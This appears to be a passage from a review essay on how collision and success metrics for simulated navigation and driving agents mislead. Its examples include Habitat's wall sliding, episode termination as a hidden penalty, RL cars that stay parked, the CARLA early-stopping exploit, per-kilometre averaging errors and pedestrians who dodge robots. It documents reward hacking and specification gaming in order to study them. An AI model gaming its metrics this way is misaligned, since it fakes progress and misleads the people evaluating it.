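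When Kadian and colleagues looked for the cause, they found that agents had learned to exploit sliding. An agent would drive into an obstacle and let the simulator slide it around. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even if that line passed through the wall, so the agent got credit for a route that no robot could drive. Suppose the shortest legal route is 8 metres and the agent's actual track is 10 metres. The score should be 8/10, or 0.8. If the straight lines cut 1 metre from the recorded length, the score rises to 8/9, or about 0.89. The real robot's bump sensors forced it to stop on contact, so it could not take this shortcut.

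The researchers then tested sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of movement error, to find the simulator settings that best predicted the robot's results. The best setting, with sliding off and no movement error, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL. Five pairs of agents still changed order. Since the contest had no movement error either, the whole improvement came from switching off sliding. The new correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same nine agents to choose the setting and to evaluate it. The correlations also depend on other details of the simulation. For example, deleting 5% of the triangles in the scanned surfaces lowered the correlation by 23%.

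The table compares the published SPL scores of agents trained with and without sliding. It gives each group's average in the room, in the room's copy and in a larger set of scanned buildings.

| Agents | Real room | Copy, sliding on | Copy, sliding off | Other buildings, sliding on | Other buildings, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained with sliding | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
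| Six trained without sliding | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

With sliding on, scores in the copy were higher than real scores by 0.16 for the first group and 0.08 for the second. With sliding off, they were about 0.05 lower for both groups. In the other buildings, the agents trained with sliding lost 44% of their score when the simulator stopped them at walls instead of letting them slide, and the others lost 27%.

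Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". In the real room, however, the agents trained with sliding did slightly better on average than the rest. The comparison is confounded, because the six agents trained without sliding had also trained with movement error and the other three had not. Still, it suggests that training with sliding didn't ruin the agents, even though testing them with sliding gave a misleading picture of their performance.

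The organisers of the 2020 Habitat contest switched sliding off, as Batra and colleagues report. Habitat's default stayed as it was.

### When success depends on sliding

Five years later, the default affected a comparison between two ways of building an agent. In image-goal navigation, the agent receives a photograph and has to find where it was taken. One agent, FGPrompt, used a small network trained only by reinforcement learning and succeeded in 92% of episodes. Another, DEBiT, used a much larger network that had first learned to work out the relative position of two camera views, and it succeeded in 94%. The extra training therefore seemed almost unnecessary.

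In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) retrained DEBiT and FGPrompt under identical conditions and examined the published code for both. DEBiT's code switched off sliding along walls. FGPrompt's code included a settings file that also switched it off, but the program never used that file, so its agents slid. The table gives success rates for the two designs under different combinations of training and testing.

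| Training | Testing | Small network | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding | With sliding | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Without sliding | Without sliding | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| With sliding | Without sliding | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| With sliding, then further training without | Without sliding | 65.7% | 79.6% |

Sliding accounted for most of the small network's success. Without it, the gap between the two designs grew from 7 percentage points to 50.

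The third row complicates this account because it shows that the small network had learned more than how to exploit sliding. When the simulator stopped it at walls, it still succeeded in 54.6% of episodes, compared with 31.7% for the same design trained under the stricter rule from the start. After another 100 million steps of training without sliding, it reached 65.7%.

Monaci and colleagues traced part of the benefit to vision. They froze the image-processing part of each trained agent and tested how well its output could predict the direction and distance from the current view to the goal. The prediction was within 2 metres and 20 degrees for 41.6% of image pairs if the agent had trained with sliding, and for 31.9% if it had not. They conjecture that an agent that keeps getting stuck rarely comes near the goal and so gets little practice at recognising it. This fits the results for the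 pretrained network, which already had a well-trained visual system and did best without sliding when it had also trained without sliding throughout.

The agents also failed in different ways. The small network trained without sliding usually signaled that it had reached the goal when it was somewhere else. The one trained with sliding mostly ran out of time far from the goal, stuck against an obstacle.

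Kadian et al. and Monaci et al. measured success and path length. Their results show that a navigation score can look excellent when wall contact is not penalized, and that the agent that earned the score may depend on that contact. Neither group reported a fall in collisions, so the results don't show whether a collision count can improve without safety improving.

### Counting the contacts

Pham and colleagues counted contacts. They ran six agents over the same routes twice, once in a simulator that let them slide along walls and once in one that stopped them on contact. With sliding, 38.5% to 56.8% of an agent's successful episodes included at least one contact, depending on the agent. OmniNav had both the highest success rate and the highest share of successes with contact.

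When the simulator stopped the agents at walls, their success rates fell by between 11.7 and 36.1 percentage points. OmniNav's rate fell the most, from 67.5% to 31.4%. The new failures were mainly on routes where the agents had touched something. Depending on the agent, 44% to 91% of the successes that had included contact became failures, compared with 11% to 42% of those that had not.

The simulator setting also lowered one collision figure and raised another. For the agent called CMA, contact occurred in 62.4% of steps when the simulator stopped it and in 8.0% when it could slide, because a stopped agent often keeps pressing against the same wall. Switching sliding on would therefore cut CMA's contact rate by 87% without changing the agent. It would also raise the share of CMA's successful episodes that included contact from 23.3% to 40.9%, because the agent would complete routes on which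 a wall had previously stopped it.

This makes it hard to compare collision rates from two papers unless both state the setting, and Pham and colleagues found only three papers in their survey that did. Even closely related benchmarks differ. *Bridging the Gap Between Learning in Discrete and Continuous Environments* (2022) used two sets of routes for agents that follow directions, one that allowed sliding and one that forbade it. Agents got stuck so easily on the second set that the researchers added a routine to free them.

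*Image2Sim* (2026), a new navigation simulator, still includes sliding and describes it as physically plausible. That may be true for some robots, since a light robot can scrape along a wall if nothing stops its motors. But sliding is a poor model of a robot with a safety bumper, and a scrape that only slows the simulated robot by a few centimetres may take off paint in the real world.

### Ending the episode at the first contact

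Many developers of navigation agents take the strictest approach and end the training episode at the first collision. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) turns this into a general method for training under constraints. It argues that an agent doesn't need to learn what to do after a violation, because an ideal policy never violates the constraints.

Ending the episode keeps the agent out of trouble, but it also changes how much reward the agent loses by colliding. Many algorithms learn a value for each action, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. After an ordinary step, the algorithm moves this estimate towards r + γV, where r is the reward just received, V is the value of the next situation and γ is the discount on later rewards. If a collision ends the episode, the target is r alone, so the agent loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards, in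 addition to any penalty the designer set.

Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, call this loss a hidden collision penalty. They trained one-tenth-scale racing cars that can back away from a wall and continue. If recovery takes τ steps, the target that reflects what happens is r + γ^(1+τ)V, where V is now the value after recovery. With their discount of 0.99 and an average recovery of 38 steps, the target keeps about 68% of that value, while ending the episode sets it to zero. The mismatch is therefore largest when recovery is quick, which is also when a collision matters least to the task.

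Cars trained under the harsher treatment, as if every collision ended the episode, crashed more often than cars trained with the researchers' full method, which accounts for the recovery time. On three simulated tracks, the harsher treatment led to crashes in 70%, 87% and 73% of test runs, compared with 3%, 30% and 33% for the full method, which also earned more reward. A conventional controller had no crashes on the first track, but only because it stopped in front of walls. The researchers attribute the higher crash rates to the hidden penalty, which makes the value drop so abruptly just before a collision that the network smooths the drop away and the car loses accuracy where it most needs it.

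A third version treated recovery as instantaneous, and its cars crashed in every test run. At least with this reward, cars seem to need a consequence beyond the explicit penalty to learn to avoid collisions.

These results don't isolate the effect of ending the episode, because the full method also subtracts a running average from the reward to keep learning stable. Without that step, accounting for recovery time gave crash rates of 50%, 97% and 93% on the three tracks, worse than the standard treatment on two of them.

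A hidden penalty can also make unwanted events rarer while making the agent worse at its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studied robots that an expert can halt with an emergency stop. When the algorithm counted no value after a stop, stops became rarer even though the researchers had attached no penalty to them, but the success rate collapsed. The researchers preferred to end the episode at a stop but still include the value of the next state in the learning target.

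Ending an episode at the first collision also deprives the agent of practice. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a simulated robot continue after its first collision and moved it to a new scene only after the second. Each collision still carried the full penalty, and the learning target still treated it as the end of the episode. During testing, any collision counted as a failure.

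| Training rule | Success, training layout | Success, unfamiliar layout |
|---|---|---|
| New scene after the first collision | 93% | 74% |
| New scene after the second collision | 96% | 80% |

The figures are averages over ten training runs for each rule. Robots trained under the more lenient rule also reached each of three success levels at least 36.7% sooner. Success here requires a route without contact, so these results are better evidence of improved avoidance than success rates from a simulator that permits sliding, although failures also include timeouts. But robots allowed fifty collisions before a new scene did worse throughout training than those allowed one, apparently because their experience filled up with near-identical failures from pushing against the same obstacle.

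### Obstacles without a body

Ending the episode at a collision is a hidden penalty only if the agent would have earned positive reward by continuing. If the agent receives a negative reward at every step, crashing can give it a higher return than continuing.

This may be what happened in early trials by Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*. The task is for a simulated robot arm to reach a point beyond two pillars that it cannot see. When a collision ended the episode, the policy trained without a special safety term ended up colliding in every training episode. Hao thought comparing against this policy would reflect its failure to learn and would not be very informative about safety margins. The pillars in the main experiments therefore have no physical body. The tip of the arm can pass through them, and each step inside a pillar incurs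 a penalty of 0.2 without ending the episode.

Hao does not explain the collapse, but the reward function may explain it. Each step subtracts the arm's distance to the goal in metres, plus 0.05. An arm that stays about 0.3 metres from the goal for the full 100 steps loses about 35 units, while one that hits a pillar at once loses less than 1, if the early trials used the same penalty. An arm that hasn't yet learned to reach the goal would therefore lose the least by crashing to end the episode.

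Because the simulated pillars have no physical body, the arm can pass through them and still reach the goal. The ordinary success rate is therefore useless as a measure of safety, since it stays near 100% even for a policy that collides in 80% of episodes. Hao instead counts the episodes in which the arm reaches the goal without touching a pillar. The policy trained with the collision penalty and no safety term did this in 92.5% of episodes when the pillars had the radius used in training, 3 centimetres, but in only 9.5% when the radius was 5.5 centimetres. It had learned to pass within 9.6 millimetres of the pillars, because the penalty is zero everywhere outside them and a wider path takes longer.

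To fix this, Hao added a penalty for coming within 8 centimetres of a pillar. The average clearance rose to 47.9 millimetres, and the arm reached the goal without contact in 89.4% of episodes even with the widest pillars. Its path was about 19% longer. With the original pillars, the two policies did not differ significantly in how often they reached the goal safely, so a test under training conditions would have missed most of the benefit.

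Hao also made the collision penalty fifty times as large. With pillars of the original size, the arm then collided in 1.0% of episodes instead of 6.5%. Its clearance grew to only 17.3 millimetres, however, and with the widest pillars it reached the goal without contact in just 18% of episodes. This is partly because the simulator lets the arm pass through pillars, which weakens the incentive to go round them. Hao therefore presents the collision rates as a measure of safety under this reward, and makes no claim about a real arm and a solid pillar.

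## Experiments in which agents avoid collisions by moving less

Hao's simulated arm could pass through pillars only because the simulator let it. Avoiding collisions by moving less needs no such help, and people who trained robots had to guard against it early on. In *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent* (1994), Floreano and Mondada evolved neural networks to drive a small two-wheeled robot round a walled course. The networks took turns controlling the robot, and those with the highest scores supplied the next generation. This is evolution and not reinforcement learning, but the score does the same job as a reward, and a network can exploit it in the same way. At each moment the score was

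Φ = V · (1 − √Δv) · (1 − i),

where V is the average speed at which the wheels turn, Δv is the difference between the two wheels' speeds (counting direction), and i is the strongest reading from the robot's proximity sensors, which rises as an obstacle gets closer. All three run from 0 to 1.

Each factor rules out a trivial solution. Without V, a robot parked in the open would get a perfect score. Without the second factor, the robot could score well by spinning on the spot with its wheels turning at full speed in opposite directions. Without the third, it could score well by pressing against a wall with its wheels still turning, because V measures wheel rotation, not distance travelled. Because of the square root, even small turns lower the score noticeably, and a Δv of only 0.04 lowers it by 20%.

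The factors also need to be multiplied, because averaging them can make a parked robot score higher than a moving one. With an average, a parked robot in the open would get (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.67, while a robot driving down a narrow passage at half speed, with Δv at 0.04 and i at 0.4, would get (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3, or 0.63. With multiplication, the parked robot gets 0 and the moving one gets 0.24.

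The reward in *DriveVLM-RL* uses the same device for a simulated car. It multiplies factors for speed, lane position, heading and stability, because a sum might let the agent make up for unsafe behaviour on one factor with a high score on another. The product doesn't rule out parking, however. The speed factor is

max(0, 1 − |v − v*| / v_max), with v* = R · v_max,

where v is the car's speed, v_max its maximum and R a safety score between 0 and 1 that neural networks assign to the scene. If R is 0, the target speed v* is also 0 and a stationary car gets full marks for speed. That is sensible when a pedestrian steps into the road, but if the networks see danger everywhere, the car can earn the speed factor in full by never setting off.

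The same group's earlier system, *VLM-RL* (2024), shows how much can depend on such networks. The researchers trained four versions of the agent that differed only in the size of the network that compares images with text. The version with the lowest collision rate averaged about 2 km/h. A badly calibrated safety score or an ordinary failure to learn could have produced that result.

### Driving agents that barely moved

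Both systems ran in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In each episode the car receives one route after another until it has driven 3,000 metres. The episode ends early if the car collides, strays more than 3 metres from the centre of its lane, or stays below 1 km/h for more than 90 seconds.

*VLM-RL* trained a comparison agent called TIRL-SAC, which received a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 at all other times. TIRL-SAC collided in 1.3% of episodes, while the paper's own agent collided in 68%. But TIRL-SAC averaged 0.01 km/h and covered 0.21 metres per episode, compared with 1,780 metres for the paper's own agent.

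This happens because an episode is worth −1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't, so a flawless driver and a parked car that nobody hits both get 0. The researchers describe parking as a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves. But as long as nobody drives into the parked car, no policy can score higher. Training is likely to find parking first because it takes no skill, and the 90-second rule doesn't discourage it because ending an episode that way carries no penalty.

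*DriveVLM-RL* retrained every agent and repeated the comparison in busier traffic, which included pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles as well as cars. The table gives five agents' results from the end of training. A language model wrote Revolve-auto's reward function as code. VLM-SR earned reward when a neural network rated an image of the scene as matching a written goal. The last column is recalculated by dividing the share of episodes with a collision by the distance per episode.

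| Agent | Episodes with a collision | Distance per episode | Collisions per km, published | Collisions per km, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIRL-SAC (collision penalty only) | 8.3% | 14 m | 130.77 | 5.9 |
| VLM-SR | 2.4% | 53 m | 42.73 | 0.45 |
| Revolve-auto | 93.0% | 1,284 m | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| The group's previous agent | 40.7% | 807 m | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| The group's new agent | 19.0% | 1,347 m | 1.61 | 0.14 |

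Revolve-auto collides in eleven times as large a share of episodes as TIRL-SAC, but it has fewer collisions per kilometre. Its per-kilometre rate is the lowest published for any agent in the study.

Most of this comes from exposure. Suppose an agent collides at random points, on average once per kilometre. It will collide in about 1.4% of episodes that last 14 metres and in about 95% of episodes that last 3 kilometres. The same agent can therefore have a very low or very high collision rate per episode, depending on how far it drives. In the earlier breakdown of expected harm, the metres driven change but the contacts per metre do not.

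An agent can lower its collisions per unit of time by waiting, so dividing by time doesn't correct for moving less. VLM-SR averaged 1.5 km/h, yet it had the study's best results for the share of episodes with a collision, collisions per 1,000 time steps, and time between collisions.

The researchers describe TIRL-SAC as an agent that barely moved, but its average speed in training was 15.2 km/h. At that speed, 14 metres takes about 3.4 seconds. A parked car would have lasted at least 90 seconds before the simulator ended the episode, and only 8.3% of episodes ended in a collision. If the speed figure is right, most episodes probably ended because the car had left its lane. This reward doesn't penalise leaving the lane, and a car that drives off the road at once avoids other cars as effectively as a parked one.

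In tests on ten set routes, the same agent barely moved. It averaged 0.45 km/h, covered 1.5 metres per trip and never reached a destination.

### Two ways to average collisions per kilometre

The published rate for TIRL-SAC, 131 collisions per kilometre, doesn't match the other figures in its row. Each episode ends at the first collision, so a collision in 8.3% of episodes means an average of 0.083 collisions per episode. Dividing that by 14.18 metres per episode gives about 5.9 collisions per kilometre. The mismatch is larger in the earlier study. *VLM-RL* reports 14,009 collisions per kilometre, but 0.013 collisions over 0.21 metres is about 62 per kilometre.

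For the details of its measures, *DriveVLM-RL* refers to *VLM-RL*, but the definition there doesn't specify how to average.

Averaging over three training runs can't explain the gap, because the published spread in distance between runs is so small that averaging their rates could give at most about 17 collisions per kilometre. A better candidate explanation is that the software calculates a rate for each episode and then averages those rates. For example, if a car drives 15 metres without a collision in each of nine episodes and crashes after half a metre in a tenth, it has one collision in 135.5 metres, or 7.4 per kilometre. But the tenth episode has a rate of 2,000 per kilometre, so the average of the ten rates is 200. TIRL-SAC's published figure would fit this method if its crashes typically happened about 0.6 metres after the start.

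Total collisions divided by total distance is the right estimate of how many collisions to expect over a given distance. Averaging each episode's collision rate gives an episode of half a metre the same weight as one of three kilometres.

The choice changes some conclusions. TIRL-SAC's published collision rate per kilometre is 161 times Revolve-auto's, but its recalculated rate is only 8 times as high. VLM-SR's published rate is 53 times Revolve-auto's, but its recalculated rate is lower than Revolve-auto's, so in this case a car that hardly moves would rank as safer even by collisions per kilometre. The group's new agent has a slightly higher published rate than its previous one, but a 72% lower recalculated rate. The recalculated rates are approximate, because the collision share covers the last 100 episodes and the distances may cover a different set.

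An agent that has no collisions also scores zero collisions per kilometre, however little it drives. In the ten-route tests, an agent called VLM-RM had no collisions, but it completed no routes and covered only 3.6 metres per trip, or about 108 metres across ten routes and three training runs. If collisions happen at a constant rate per metre, having none in 108 metres is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 28 per kilometre. The worst agent that completed any routes had about 5 per kilometre. VLM-RM's lack of collisions is therefore almost no evidence that it drives carefully, and readers can see the problem much faster from its success rate of 0%.

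An agent can also lower its collision rate per kilometre by driving more. If it has two collisions on a 10-kilometre delivery round and then drives another 10 kilometres around an empty block, its rate halves, though it has made no more deliveries. Dividing collisions by completed trips avoids this and gives a parked car no credit. In the same tests, the new agent had about 0.35 collisions per completed trip, compared with 0.25 for the previous agent and 1.0 for Chen-SAC, a faster agent with a hand-written reward. The first two figures come from about six and three collisions respectively, too few to rank those two agents. The new agent's collisions were much gentler, at an average of 1.75 km/h compared with 10.09 km/h.

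### Stopping early to win a driving contest

The CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving programs, already used a score that combined progress with safety. Stopping early still paid.

Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the driving score for a route is the percentage of the route completed times a penalty factor. The factor starts at 1, and every infraction multiplies it by a fixed number: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object and 0.7 for running a red light. Two collisions with vehicles reduce the factor to 0.36, and ten reduce it to 0.006.

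Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out what this rewards. Suppose a car commits infractions at a steady rate, so that each kilometre multiplies its penalty factor by I. If it drives a fraction x of a route that is L kilometres long, its expected score is roughly

S(x) = 100 · x · I^(Lx).

The first part grows in proportion to distance, while the second shrinks exponentially. To find the maximum, take the logarithm of S and set its derivative to zero:

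1/x + L ln I = 0, so x = −1/(L ln I).

The best stopping distance is Lx = −1/ln I, which doesn't depend on the length of the route. For their own car, the researchers estimated that I = 0.43 and L = 10.295 kilometres, so the best plan was to stop after 1.18 kilometres, or 11.5% of the route. The formula gives a score of about 4.2 for stopping there and about 0.02 for driving the whole route.

A car has to drive quite well before finishing the route is worthwhile. On routes of this length, stopping early is better whenever I is below 0.907. If the car's only fault is hitting vehicles, I is below 0.907 when it hits more than one every 5.3 kilometres.

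Because I and L were estimates, the researchers told the car to stop after 1.5 kilometres. According to the formula, this lowers the score by only about 0.1 points compared with stopping at the ideal distance. They then ran the same program on 20 official validation routes, with and without the instruction to stop. They tested one version whose training data included the town where the routes are and one whose training data didn't.

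| Training data | Stops early | Route completed | Penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the test town | No | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Includes the test town | Yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Excludes the test town | No | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Excludes the test town | Yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Stopping early multiplied the first car's score by more than five, although the car drove no better. Without the instruction to stop early, the score was well above the 0.02 that the formula predicts for a whole route. Infractions probably don't occur at a steady rate, and a few routes with few infractions can raise the average a lot.

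The car didn't learn the stopping rule. Its developers did the calculation from the scoring rules and added a line of code that sets the target speed to zero. They had trained the car's network without a reward, by having it imitate a rule-based planner with access to information a real car wouldn't have. This is specification gaming by the contestants, who were open about it, called the incentive counterproductive and proposed a fix. Their entry came first in one track of the 2024 CARLA contest and second in the other.

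Two other rules limited the penalties for stopping. The penalty for driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic applies each time the car completes a quarter of the route, so a car that stops at 11.5% never incurs it. And when a car does nothing for 180 simulated seconds, the simulator ends the route and moves on to the next one, so the car can't incur any more infractions on the route where it stopped.

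No high-scoring entry on the Leaderboard had completed more than 18.1% of the distance. Zimmerlin and colleagues take this to mean that all of them used some version of early stopping, deliberately or not. This isn't certain, because cars that get stuck would also have low completion. But when CARLA announced new rules for March 2025, it confirmed that participants had learned to score better by ending a route partway through.

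### How the repaired score works

Zimmerlin and colleagues suggested multiplying completion by the penalty factor for one kilometre instead of the factor for the whole drive. The score is then 100 · x · I, where x is the fraction of the route completed and I is the one-kilometre factor, and it rises steadily until the end of the route.

The organisers chose a different repair. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is

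P = 1 / (1 + Σ c_j n_j),

where n_j is the number of infractions of type j and c_j is the weight for that type. The weight is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.6 for a static object and 0.4 for a red light. If the weighted infractions add up at a steady rate of k per kilometre, the score after a fraction x of the route is

S(x) = 100x / (1 + kLx),

and its slope, 100/(1 + kLx)², is always positive. A car with a steady rate of infractions therefore always gains by continuing.

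Driving farther can still add little to the score, however. A car that hits 1.65 vehicles per kilometre and commits no other infractions has I = 0.43 under the old rules. Under the new rules, it would score 4.9 if it stopped at 1.18 kilometres, 7.2 if it stopped halfway along the route and 7.8 if it reached the end, so driving the second half would add about 0.6 points.

The new formula also helps little when the risk is concentrated in one place. A first collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.59, compared with 0.60 under the old rules. The formulas differ mainly after many infractions. Ten such collisions multiply the score by 0.125 under the new rules and by 0.006 under the old. Suppose a car has driven 90% of a route without an infraction and the last stretch includes a difficult junction. If the chance of hitting one vehicle there is above about 24%, the car still gets a higher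 score on average by stopping before the junction. The threshold was 25% under the old rules. To exploit this, a program would have to recognise the difficult stretch in advance, which is harder than detecting that it has driven 1.5 kilometres.

In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) used the new formula without early stopping and reported distance and collisions per kilometre alongside the score. They took a driving program of the same design as the one in the stopping experiment and gave it an extra input, a warning signal from a network that estimates collision risk from recent video. They trained the warning network in two ways, the second of which trained it to concentrate its warnings on the short stretch of video where the danger is. The reported results are averages over three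 evaluations on the validation routes.

| Program | Distance driven | Collisions per km | Route completed | Penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.9 km | 1.647 | 39.3% | 0.182 | 4.44 |
| With warnings, first method | 89.9 km | 1.871 | 36.2% | 0.187 | 4.44 |
| With warnings, second method | 104.3 km | 1.609 | 41.9% | 0.217 | 5.07 |

The program with the second kind of warning drove further and had slightly fewer collisions per kilometre than the original. Multiplying distance by rate gives about 168 collisions for this program and 161 for the original, so a plain count would have made the better program look worse. The program with the first kind of warning had 14% more collisions per kilometre than the original, yet its penalty factor was slightly better and its driving score was the same. Its penalty factor probably benefited from the shorter distance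 it drove, since the factor still depends on the total number of infractions. Even under the repaired rules, the penalty factor therefore has to be read alongside the distance driven.

### Fewer failures without standing still

Some agents avoid more collisions without driving less. In the *DriveVLM-RL* comparison, the share of training episodes with a collision fell from 40.7% for the group's previous agent to 19.0% for the new one. Average speed stayed about the same, at 22.5 and 23.1 km/h, and the new agent drove 67% farther per episode, so lower exposure can't explain the fall in collisions. The improvement is less clear in the ten-route tests, where the new agent completed more trips but also had more collisions.

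Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning to train a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving. The reinforcement learning penalised collisions and leaving the road. In the most difficult test scenarios, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures (collisions or departures from the road) than imitation alone. The researchers also compared the policy's progress along its route with the recorded driver's, which would reveal whether it was avoiding failures by moving less. Imitation also discourages stopping unnecessarily, because human drivers seldom do so on an open road. TIRL-SAC had no human driving to imitate and no reward for progress.

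In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested more directly for stalling. Their simulated road users provide traffic for testing driverless cars, and an operator can steer them towards safer behaviour, closer adherence to the road, lower speed or gentler acceleration. The model learned from recorded traffic without reinforcement learning, but it does use reward-like scores, including a safety score that penalises collisions, closeness to other objects and a short time to collision.

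An early version did very well on the speed score, which penalises speed, with a response six times as large as the final model's. The operator had asked for slower traffic, but the model improved the score by bringing most of the steered road users to a halt. 76% of them stalled, meaning that they moved less than 0.1 metres in a time step, and the average speed was 61% of the speed in the recordings.

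The researchers therefore reported three further measurements with each score: the share of road users that stall, their average speed as a percentage of the recorded speed, and the share that leave the road. When they steered the final model towards safety, the safety score improved, stalling rose by only 0.9 percentage points compared with the unsteered model, and road users averaged 97.9% of the recorded speed. Lu and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from defensive driving, such as leaving more space and giving way. The measurements rule out widespread stalling as the explanation, but they don't show how many collisions the steering prevented, because the safety score also improves when road users keep further apart.

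The experiment compares the steered model with the same model unsteered. This helps because recorded traffic contains many parked and waiting vehicles, so a stall rate alone would be hard to interpret. Steering towards lower speed at the normal setting raised stalling by 2.1 percentage points, and road users kept 94.7% of the recorded speed. At five times that setting, the increase in stalling was 4.6 points and road users kept 89.1% of the recorded speed, while the speed score continued to improve.

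## Experiments in which other road users bear the risk

When one driver drives defensively, as Lu and colleagues describe, the other driver also avoids a collision, even if they did nothing to prevent it. An agent among considerate people can therefore have a low collision count because they swerve, brake or wait for it.

Suppose that in a share q of its encounters the agent takes a course that would end in contact, and that the other party evades it in a share e of those. The agent then collides in a share

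q · (1 − e)

of encounters, and other people have to take evasive action in a share q · e. In an invented example, a delivery robot has q = 10% and e = 90%, so 1% of encounters end in a collision and people dodge in 9%. After more training, the robot drives more boldly and people notice it sooner. Now q = 20% and e = 99%, so collisions fall to 0.2% of encounters while dodging rises to 19.8%. The collision rate has fallen by 80%, but people have to get out of the robot's way more than twice as often.

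An agent avoids the collision penalty whether it or someone else prevents the collision. Training can therefore teach the agent to rely on other people, but only if the simulated people can react.

### Pedestrians who can and cannot see the robot

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, trained a simulated robot to cross a crowd. The pedestrians start at random points on a circle with a radius of 4 metres and walk to the opposite side. A program called ORCA steers them, on the assumption that everyone shares the work of avoiding collisions. The robot earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.25 for a collision. It also loses up to 0.1 at each step that brings it within 20 centimetres of a person. The reward includes no penalty for a pedestrian's detour or delay.

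In one setting, the pedestrians reacted to the robot as they did to each other. In the other, they couldn't see the robot, so they didn't react to it. The table gives results from 500 test crossings in each setting.

| Robot's method | Collisions, robot invisible | Collisions, robot visible | Time within 20 cm of a person, robot visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| CADRL | 22% | 3% | 10% |
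| LSTM-RL | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| SARL | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| LM-SARL | 0% | 0% | 3% |

ORCA doesn't learn, so better training can't explain why its collision rate fell from 57% in the invisible setting to 0% in the visible one. Most of the drop probably comes from pedestrians avoiding it, although the researchers also gave ORCA an extra 10 centimetres of clearance in the visible setting. CADRL does learn, but it considers only one pedestrian at a time. If it had behaved identically in both settings, the pedestrians would have prevented about 86% of its collisions. This estimate is rough because the invisible setting also dropped the penalty for coming too close.

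CADRL's collision rate was only two percentage points higher than SARL's (3% against 1%), but CADRL spent five times as large a share of its trips within 20 centimetres of a pedestrian, or about 1.1 seconds of an average 10.8-second trip. This measure misses pedestrians who keep the gap above 20 centimetres by jumping aside. Chen and colleagues report travel times for the robot but not for the pedestrians. Running the same crowd with and without the robot would show how much it delays them.

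The collision rate measures how well the robot avoids people unaided if it is invisible to them, but how well the robot and the crowd avoid each other if it is visible. Training with a visible robot is closer to real life and may also help avoid the freezing robot problem, in which a robot that expects no cooperation finds no safe path through a dense crowd and stops. LM-SARL, the paper's full method, didn't freeze in either setting. It crossed in 10.5 seconds when invisible and 10.6 when visible, though a denser crowd might leave less room for a robot that gets no help.

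### At-fault collisions in nuPlan and NAVSIM

Simulated traffic involves the same choice. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) present nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. Each test starts from a recorded scene, in which the program being tested, called a planner, takes over one car. The other vehicles either replay the recording or adjust their speed to whatever is ahead of them, including the planner's car. Pedestrians and cyclists always replay the recording, and so never react to the car, because the researchers considered them often uncooperative and hard to model.

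*NAVSIM* (2024) describes a related benchmark in which the planner commits to a path for four seconds while all the traffic replays. Its score for a scene is

A · D · (5P + 5T + 2K) / 12,

where D is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise, P is progress, T is 1 if the car keeps enough time to a possible collision, and K is comfort. A is 0 after an at-fault collision with a road user, 0.5 after one with a static object, and 1 otherwise.

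NAVSIM ignores collisions in which another vehicle hits the car while the car is stationary. Neither benchmark penalizes the car when another vehicle hits it from behind. *nuReasoning* (2026), a later benchmark, states a rule of this kind in full.

| Contact | At fault? |
|---|---|
| The tested car is stopped | No |
| The tested car, while moving, hits something stopped | Yes |
| The front of the moving car makes contact | Yes |
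| Something hits the rear of the moving car | No |
| Contact at the side of the moving car | Only if it is off the drivable area or across several lanes |

These exclusions make sense when the surrounding traffic replays a recording. If the tested car stops for a pedestrian a second earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind may drive into it, because a replayed car can't react. Counting that collision would penalise the tested car for being cautious.

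But the place of contact is weak evidence of who created the danger. A car can pull into a gap that is too small, or stop across a junction, and leave another driver no time to brake. If that driver hits the first car's rear, or hits the first car after it has stopped, the rule counts the first car as blameless.

NAVSIM's score leaves out certain rear collisions, and this may also make rear-facing cameras seem less useful. In tests, a planner with only forward-facing cameras scored 83.8 out of 100, while two planners with cameras all round scored 83.4 and 84.0. The researchers suspect that seeing behind the car matters less because of the scoring rule, but the planners differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove this.

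Some papers make it easy to overlook that the score excludes some collisions. *AutoDrive-P³* (2026) labels the collision part of the score "No Collision", though a car that another vehicle hits from behind can still get full marks.

### Whether an agent should answer only for its own errors

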